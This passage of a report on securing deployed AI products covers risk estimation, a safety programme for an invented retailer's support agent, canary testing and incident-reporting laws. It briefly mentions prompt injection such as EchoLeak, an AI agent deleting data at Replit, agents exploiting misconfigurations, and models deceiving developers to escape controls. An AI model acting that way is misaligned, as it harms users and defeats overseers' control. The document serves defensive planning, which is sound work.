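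TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk* bears on Narayanan and Kapoor's fear that speculative risks would crowd out security. It suggests that recent policy has favoured risks that fit existing security frameworks over the wider range that experts named. Its example is the US government's response to Mythos Preview's hacking ability. This concern involves both capability and security, so the example hardly shows that one has displaced the other.

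### Why counting incidents cannot rank the risks

Suppose security failures in AI products cause 1,000 losses a year of $5 million each, or $5 billion in total. Suppose also that a much worse kind of event has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year and would cost $1 trillion. Its expected cost is

0.01 × $1 trillion = $10 billion a year

which is twice as much. Yet after ten years a catalogue would probably list 10,000 product failures and no catastrophe, because the chance of ten years without one is about 90 per cent.

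If the yearly chance were 0.1 per cent, the expected cost would be $1 billion, and the product failures would be worse. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be 99 per cent. Such a record is nearly as likely in either case, so we can't use it to tell which risk is larger. By the usual 95 per cent standard, it would rule out only a yearly chance above about 26 per cent, and only if the chance stayed constant, which is doubtful when the models keep changing.

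Average severity scores can also be similar for risks with very different chances of catastrophe. An outcome certain to be "substantial" scores 3 on the Delphi scale, and so does a risk with an even chance of being negligible or catastrophic. The expected financial loss is at most $100 million for the first and at least $50 billion for the second. The scores in the table differ by only 0.05 points, while the chances of catastrophe range from 12.8 to 21.5 per cent.

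Expected cost also doesn't show whether a loss is recoverable. A company can insure against frequent, bounded losses and learn from each one, but a society may not recover from an extreme loss. How much extra weight to give extreme losses is a question of values. To estimate the chance of one, researchers need evidence other than a count of incidents, such as tests of what models can do and close study of near misses. In a catalogue, the Hugging Face intrusion and a chatbot's open storage bucket would each count as one incident, but the intrusion reveals much more about what capable agents might do.

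Security failures in products may also cause widespread harm, because many companies depend on the same components. Attackers who wanted to destroy data instead of stealing credentials could have used the malicious LiteLLM releases to harm many companies at once, without needing a larger model.

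## A safety programme for deployed AI products

Most of the failures in these cases had ordinary fixes, such as cancelling a key or changing a storage setting. A safety programme makes someone responsible for this kind of work and puts it in a sensible order.

This example uses an invented online retailer with 500 employees, two of whom work on security. Its AI customer-support agent answers about 60,000 emails and chat messages a month, looks up orders and can issue refunds. An outside provider runs the model, and the agent reaches it through a gateway on the retailer's own server. The estimates of staff time below are planning guesses for the first year, in working days.

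| Step | Cost | How failure shows | Case it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Name an owner | 45 days | A known problem stays open because each team thinks another has it | LiteLLM's uncancelled master key |
| 2. List models, data flows and credentials | 25 days | A log, bill or key turns up that is not on the list | Prompts forwarded to unknown sellers |
| 3. Cut access to what each task needs | 20 days | The agent can change a record that has nothing to do with its task | Replit deletion |
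| 4. Vet and pin suppliers | 20 days | A server installs a version nobody chose | Malicious LiteLLM releases |
| 5. Close and patch exposed systems | 30 days | A server or storage bucket answers a stranger | 302.ai's open files, LiteLLM gateway flaw |
| 6. Separate untrusted content from private data | 40 days | A test message obtains another customer's order | EchoLeak |
| 7. Watch for misuse | 50 days | Victims notice before the company does | Espionage with Claude Code, Grok's images |
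| 8. Test | 25 days | Tests still pass after someone disables a control on purpose | Prompts stolen at three providers |
| 9. Respond and report | 15 days | A drill ends with the exposed key still working | LiteLLM's October images, which stayed available while staff slept |
| 10. Bring in outside auditors | 10 days and a $40,000 fee | The auditor repeats the company's account without trying the controls | Privacy labels that relied on providers' promises |

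The steps take 280 days in total, or about one and a quarter full-time jobs. At $600 a day plus the auditor's fee, the first year costs $208,000. If a serious breach would cost the retailer $2 million, the programme pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of one by a little over 10 percentage points. A retailer that started with a 5 per cent chance could not recover the full cost this way. It might do only the first six steps. The first five take half the total time and deal with most of the failures that did not require a capable model, and the sixth is worth adding because the retailer's agent reads messages from strangers.

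### An owner, a list and narrower access

The owner should be a manager who can switch the agent off without asking the team that built it. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a draft revision of NIST guidance, recommends that organisations record technology risks in registers and use these to inform the enterprise's risk profile, so that senior leaders can provide oversight and money. One entry in the retailer's register might read "gateway key exposed", with a name, a deadline and a condition for closing it. The condition should be that somebody has tried the old key and failed to get in. A test like that at LiteLLM in May would have shown that the master key still worked, more than four months before the attacker used it.

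The owner can make the list by following one test message through the product and writing down every company that receives it, how long each keeps it and which credentials protect it. The list should also include the exceptions to each retention promise, since a change of model can change the terms. It goes out of date quickly, so most of the work is keeping it current.

The agent should also have its own account. If it uses an employee's account, the logs can't show which of them issued a refund, and cancelling the agent's access locks the employee out too. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) is the second part of a series NIST is publishing on how agents should prove their identity and receive permissions.

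A company can cut an agent's access mostly by setting limits in ordinary software. The retailer could let the agent read orders but not edit them, and refund at most $50 at a time and $2,000 a day. Staff would have to approve larger refunds, as they did before the retailer deployed the agent. If someone hijacked the agent and nobody noticed for three days, the retailer would lose at most $6,000 in refunds.

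### Suppliers, open servers and strangers' messages

Before signing a contract, the retailer should ask the inference provider who else will handle its customers' messages and how quickly it would report a breach. It should also pin outside software by fingerprint, because LiteLLM's October release was unsafe despite having a valid signature. The retailer can wait a week to install routine upgrades but not security fixes, so somebody has to read the suppliers' security notices every working day.

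A weekly scan from outside the network shows which machines accept connections from the internet. Some of the retailer's internal machines need checking too, because its agent works inside the network and could reach a database that has no password. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, published in October 2026 by NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA, sets out ten practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. ("Super intelligence" has been the US government's official term for AI since September 2026.) The agencies say these organisations should expect agents to often find and exploit misconfigurations. They recommend limiting each agent to an approved list of network addresses where possible, and sending any traffic it needs through a monitored gateway. They add that the practices may also suit companies that deploy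 such agents.

The sixth step is harder for a support agent than for most office assistants. The agent has to read strangers' messages, look at private orders and send replies, so the retailer can't remove any part of Willison's "lethal trifecta". But it can limit the private data by using ordinary code to identify the customer from a signed-in account and give the model only that customer's orders. A planted instruction could then expose only the sender's own data. People can forge email addresses, so a customer who writes by email would have to sign in before the agent discusses an order. Some customers will find this annoying, and the retailer will probably have to defend the rule to its sales staff.

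### Watching for misuse

The retailer's customers are more likely to attempt refund fraud than espionage. Warning signs include many refund requests from one account, repeated refusals and a sudden rise in the bill for the model. The inference provider may watch for more serious misuse, but it doesn't know which refunds are normal.

Most of the time is spent checking false alarms. Suppose one message in 1,000 is attempted fraud, and a filter catches 90 per cent of these but also flags 1 per cent of honest messages. It will raise about 650 alerts a month, of which 54 will be actual fraud attempts. At three minutes each, checking the alerts takes 33 hours a month, which accounts for nearly all of the 50 days in the table. Halving the number of false alarms would save almost half of that time, so tuning the filter is worth some effort.

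Investigators also need logs. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to keep logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, but Pustozerova and colleagues point out that someone may corrupt an agent's memory in small steps over a longer period. They add that the law doesn't specify which details of tool use or memory to record. But the longer a company keeps its logs, the more data a thief can steal. The retailer could keep a record of the agent's actions for a year and delete the text of conversations after 30 days.

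### Tests and how to grade them

The retailer's staff can run some tests themselves, by planting harmless instructions in messages and seeing whether the agent follows them. They should decide beforehand which results would lead them to take the agent out of service, because a team that has just finished a product will be tempted to excuse a bad score.

How testers summarise their results also matters, because an average can hide serious failures. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) illustrates this with the leaking of email addresses, using figures from a public benchmark on an early version of GPT-4. With an address in its context, the model disclosed it in none of the trials when it had seen no example of disclosure, in 51 per cent after one example and in 84 per cent after three. The average of 45 per cent hides both the model's resistance without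 examples and its high failure rate after three. Galdon Clavell and colleagues grade by the worst result, which here earns the lowest grade, E.

Their thresholds are a first attempt. A disclosure rate of 60 per cent or more counts as the highest severity, but they accept that in regulated settings a single leak may deserve a higher rating than its frequency suggests. The retailer should be stricter and treat any disclosure of another customer's order as a failure, because the model never sees that order unless the lookup code is broken.

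### How many canaries to send

The retailer can't inspect its inference provider's servers, but it can send canaries like those Dragos used. Suppose the provider leaks a share p of requests, and a thief who obtains a secret tries it with probability q. One canary then raises an alarm with probability pq, and the chance that at least one of n canaries does so is

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − pq)ⁿ

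If p is 1 per cent and q is 20 per cent, pq is 0.2 per cent. The chance of detection is then 18 per cent with 100 canaries, 63 per cent with 500 and 95 per cent with about 1,500. Sending 1,500 a month would add 2.5 per cent to the retailer's traffic. If the retailer split them equally among three providers, its chance of detecting a leak of this size at any given provider would be only 63 per cent.

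The formula assumes that every request has the same chance of leaking, that the requests are independent, and that the thief decides separately about each secret. It also assumes that the canaries look like ordinary messages and that the alarms work. The late October thefts that Dragos found don't fit these assumptions, because the intruder took everything in a few short periods.

A thief who takes everything for 7.2 hours in a 30-day month also gets 1 per cent of the requests, if traffic is steady. The retailer's chance of detection then depends on when it sends its 1,500 canaries and on how the thief behaves:

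| Theft | Timing of the canaries | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| A random 1% of requests | Any | 95% |
| Everything for 7.2 hours | Evenly over the month | 96% |
| Everything for 7.2 hours | All in one batch | 1% |
| Everything for 30 minutes | Evenly over the month | About 21% |
| Everything for 7.2 hours, by a thief with a 20% chance of trying any secrets at all | Evenly over the month | About 20% |

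With even spacing, about 15 canaries fall within the 7.2 hours, and the thief will probably try at least one of them. If the canaries are in a single batch, the thief takes all of them or, far more often, none. Evenly spaced canaries are 29 minutes apart, so a half-hour theft usually captures only one. In the last row, extra canaries hardly help, because the thief either tests everything stolen or sells it without testing any.

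The retailer should therefore send a canary roughly every half hour, day and night. If none raises an alarm, that is weaker evidence of safety than the 95 per cent suggests, because the test measures only the product of p and q. If a provider leaked every request to a thief who tries one secret in 1,000, there would still be a 22 per cent chance that none of 1,500 canaries raised an alarm.

### When something goes wrong

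*Public AI App Data Exposure* (Jungco, 2026) recommends that a company whose data has reached a public AI app verify the exposure, preserve the evidence, contain the risk and work out whom it must notify. Preserving evidence can conflict with acting quickly, and the pressure for speed is growing. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) reports that CISA issued guidance on 3 December on defending against increasingly common AI-driven attacks. The retailer can avoid most of the conflict if the switch that stops the agent also saves a copy of its logs.

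Twice a year, someone should run a drill in which they pretend that a key has leaked and time how long the key takes to stop working. At least one drill should happen at night. NIST, NSA and CISA also recommend drills, and they advise organisations to verify and strengthen containment before restarting an agent.

The three agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the operator's limits. An action caused by prompt injection doesn't count, because an adversary instructed it. By this definition, the Replit deletion would probably be a control incident, but a real attack through EchoLeak would not. The retailer needs one register for both kinds of incident and for near misses, because the same excessive permission could lead to either kind.

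Outsiders need a way to report problems too. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting flaws or incidents in AI. Only three allowed anonymous reports, and the forms ranged from 7 to 53 fields. Many of the researchers consulted for the paper didn't know the channels existed. Developers said they needed to know the model's version and how the user had accessed it, but most forms asked only for the model's name.

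FLARE-AI lets people send one report to several developers and databases at once. The retailer could simply publish a security contact address and record the model, version and gateway settings for each complaint, so it can forward a useful report to its suppliers. It should remove customers' details before forwarding anything. Experts consulted by Pustozerova and colleagues warned that incident reports can leak data and that attackers may target the systems that collect them.

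### Voluntary frameworks

Much of the published guidance is still in draft. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) adapts NIST's general security framework to AI. It covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. The general framework's six functions are govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. The retailer's ten steps fit these fairly well, with the owner under "govern", the list under "identify" and the next four steps under "protect". NIST is still reviewing comments on the December 2025 draft, according to *Cyber SI Profile*, its page for the renamed project.

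NIST hasn't yet published the document most relevant to the retailer. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* describes a plan to select security controls for five uses of AI, including chat assistants and single agents. So far NIST has released only an outline for predictive AI (systems that score or forecast). NIST (2026) has also updated its taxonomy of attacks to focus on agents, in a draft released on 9 November and open for comment until 18 December.

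OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software weaknesses, publishes a top ten for language-model applications and another for agents. In *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) judge that OWASP covers attacks on AI systems, only partly covers supply chains and tool use, and does not cover harmful content. By that assessment, a company could work through both lists without considering images like Grok's. They give Cisco's own framework the top rating in every row of the same comparison. Because Cisco sells security products, the comparison is more useful for finding gaps than for choosing a framework.

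None of these documents binds the retailer unless a customer, insurer or contract requires it to follow one. The October practices are also voluntary (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). Galdon Clavell and colleagues report at least 74 AI risk taxonomies, so a small company would do better to pick one and work through it than to compare them all.

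### Who must report, and who must admit auditors

The binding rules mostly apply to developers of very capable models, or to providers of systems that the European Union classes as high-risk.

| Rule | Who must comply | Main duty | Starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Protect the model and report serious incidents | In force |
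| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Report serious incidents | 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, main high-risk rules | Providers, with some duties for deployers | Cybersecurity, logs, human oversight and other requirements | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
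| Illinois's SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Annual independent audit | 1 January 2028 |
| White House Accord | Six companies, voluntarily | Safety team and outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |

Recent EU amendments postponed the main high-risk rules but, according to Pustozerova and colleagues, kept the earlier date for incident reports. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a way to show that they meet Article 55. Its ninth commitment covers serious incidents, which developers report to the EU's AI Office. Pustozerova and colleagues consider this commitment the most detailed European instrument on incident reporting.

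A support agent that answers questions about deliveries is probably not high-risk, but it probably would be if the retailer let it decide who may buy on credit. For most retailers, privacy law imposes the more immediate duty. European data protection law, for example, normally gives a company 72 hours to report a breach of personal data to the authorities, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

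New York's law uses the same compute threshold as California's, and both define a large frontier developer as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Under the bill text in New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the 72-hour reporting period begins when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or has enough facts to reasonably believe that one has. California's 15-day period begins at discovery, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law. Both laws give developers 24 hours to warn the authorities of an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

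Lawyers disagree about how well these laws fit together. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three states' laws substantially harmonised and a national standard in practice. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, emphasises that New York's shorter reporting deadline departs markedly from California's law. A developer can meet both deadlines by reporting to both states within 72 hours.

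The definition of an incident is a bigger limitation than the deadline. In both states, a critical safety incident is one of four things:

- access to or theft of a frontier model's weights that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a single event that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, through weapons assistance, unsupervised crime or cyberattack, or loss of control
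- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to defeat its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

None of the failures in this comparison clearly has to be reported under these provisions. The Hugging Face intrusion comes closest, but it injured nobody and would probably count only if OpenAI's models had deceived OpenAI to escape its controls. A developer that lost a million customers' conversations would not have to report the loss under these provisions, though privacy laws might require it to.

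New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. California and New York both exempt incident reports from public-records laws and will publish only anonymised summaries, California from January 2027 and New York a year later.

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says that Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026, and that some duties start in 2027 and the audits a year later. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the audit requirement as a notable difference from the California and New York laws, on which Illinois modelled much of its own. LegiScan's bill summary, *IL SB0315* (2026), says the law also sets rules for the auditors' access and for publishing results.

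The White House Accord will bring in auditors a year earlier, but only at Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (3 December 2026) that the six had agreed to hire them by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the first auditors may start work before they know what standards to check against.

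The retailer can give its own auditor a more practical task. The auditor could try a few cancelled keys, check whether each pinned component matches its fingerprint, and ask the agent for another customer's order. The contract should let the auditor pick the samples, and the fee should not depend on the result.

### Where frontier safety frameworks fit in

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published plan for handling dangerous capabilities. The developer sets thresholds, such as the ability to help someone build a biological weapon, tests each model against them, and applies stronger safeguards when a model crosses one. California and New York require large frontier developers to publish frameworks that cover ten listed subjects. The only item on cybersecurity is about protecting unreleased model weights from theft or tampering. The list doesn't mention customers' prompts, publishing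 credentials or the permissions customers give agents.

A developer could therefore follow its framework perfectly and still leave a log database open, and the retailer could complete all ten steps while the developer of its model sold that model to spies. The framework covers whether a model is safe enough to release and with which safeguards, while the product programme covers everything that people connect to the model afterwards. A company that both trains models and sells products needs both, preferably with one person who can see both registers.

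A more capable model may use a permission in ways the old one did not, so the retailer should repeat its tests and review the agent's access before switching models. It can start with the report that California's law requires with each new frontier model, which must state the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. The state reporting laws require developers to report incidents to the authorities but not to business customers, so the retailer should ask for a notification clause in its contract.

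Developers also need reports from the companies that deploy their models. A retailer that notices a new type of planted instruction may have found a weakness that affects every product built on the model. Because frontier frameworks concentrate on catastrophic risks, such a report might not trigger any action under the framework, so it should also go to the developer's product security team.

### Evidence that the controls work

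The cases give some support to several technical steps. In Wang and colleagues' replications, limits on tools worked better than instructions, though the two were tested on different tasks. Anthropic's filters stopped every attack in one browsing test. Pinning software versions protected LiteLLM's Docker users in March, and Dragos's canaries revealed breaches that three providers had missed.

These results come from tests of single controls, often on artificial tasks or run by the seller. They don't show how many breaches a company would avoid by adopting the whole set. The controls also overlap, so a company can't just add up their benefits. For example, if the retailer's agent sees only one customer's orders, a better filter for planted instructions prevents less additional harm.

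There seems to be no comparable evidence for the organisational steps. Nobody appears to have compared breach rates at companies with and without an owner, though it is reasonable to think that an owner would have cancelled LiteLLM's key. In Cisco's own research, only 29 per cent of companies said they were fully equipped against AI threats, but this is a measure of their confidence. Longpre and colleagues had security researchers try their reporting system with real flaws, which helped to improve the form but did not measure whether developers made repairs sooner. Galdon Clavell and colleagues show that an auditor can turn a named risk into a grade, but not whether audited products leak less.

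The new laws will produce little of this evidence soon. Illinois's audits are more than a year away, and the state summaries will cover only rare, severe incidents. Insurers could do better by comparing claims from companies that adopted particular controls at different times. They would have to account for careful companies, which adopt more controls and may also notice more breaches. Until someone does this, the retailer can rely only on its own measurements, such as how long an exposed key keeps working and how many of its machines respond to unauthenticated requests.
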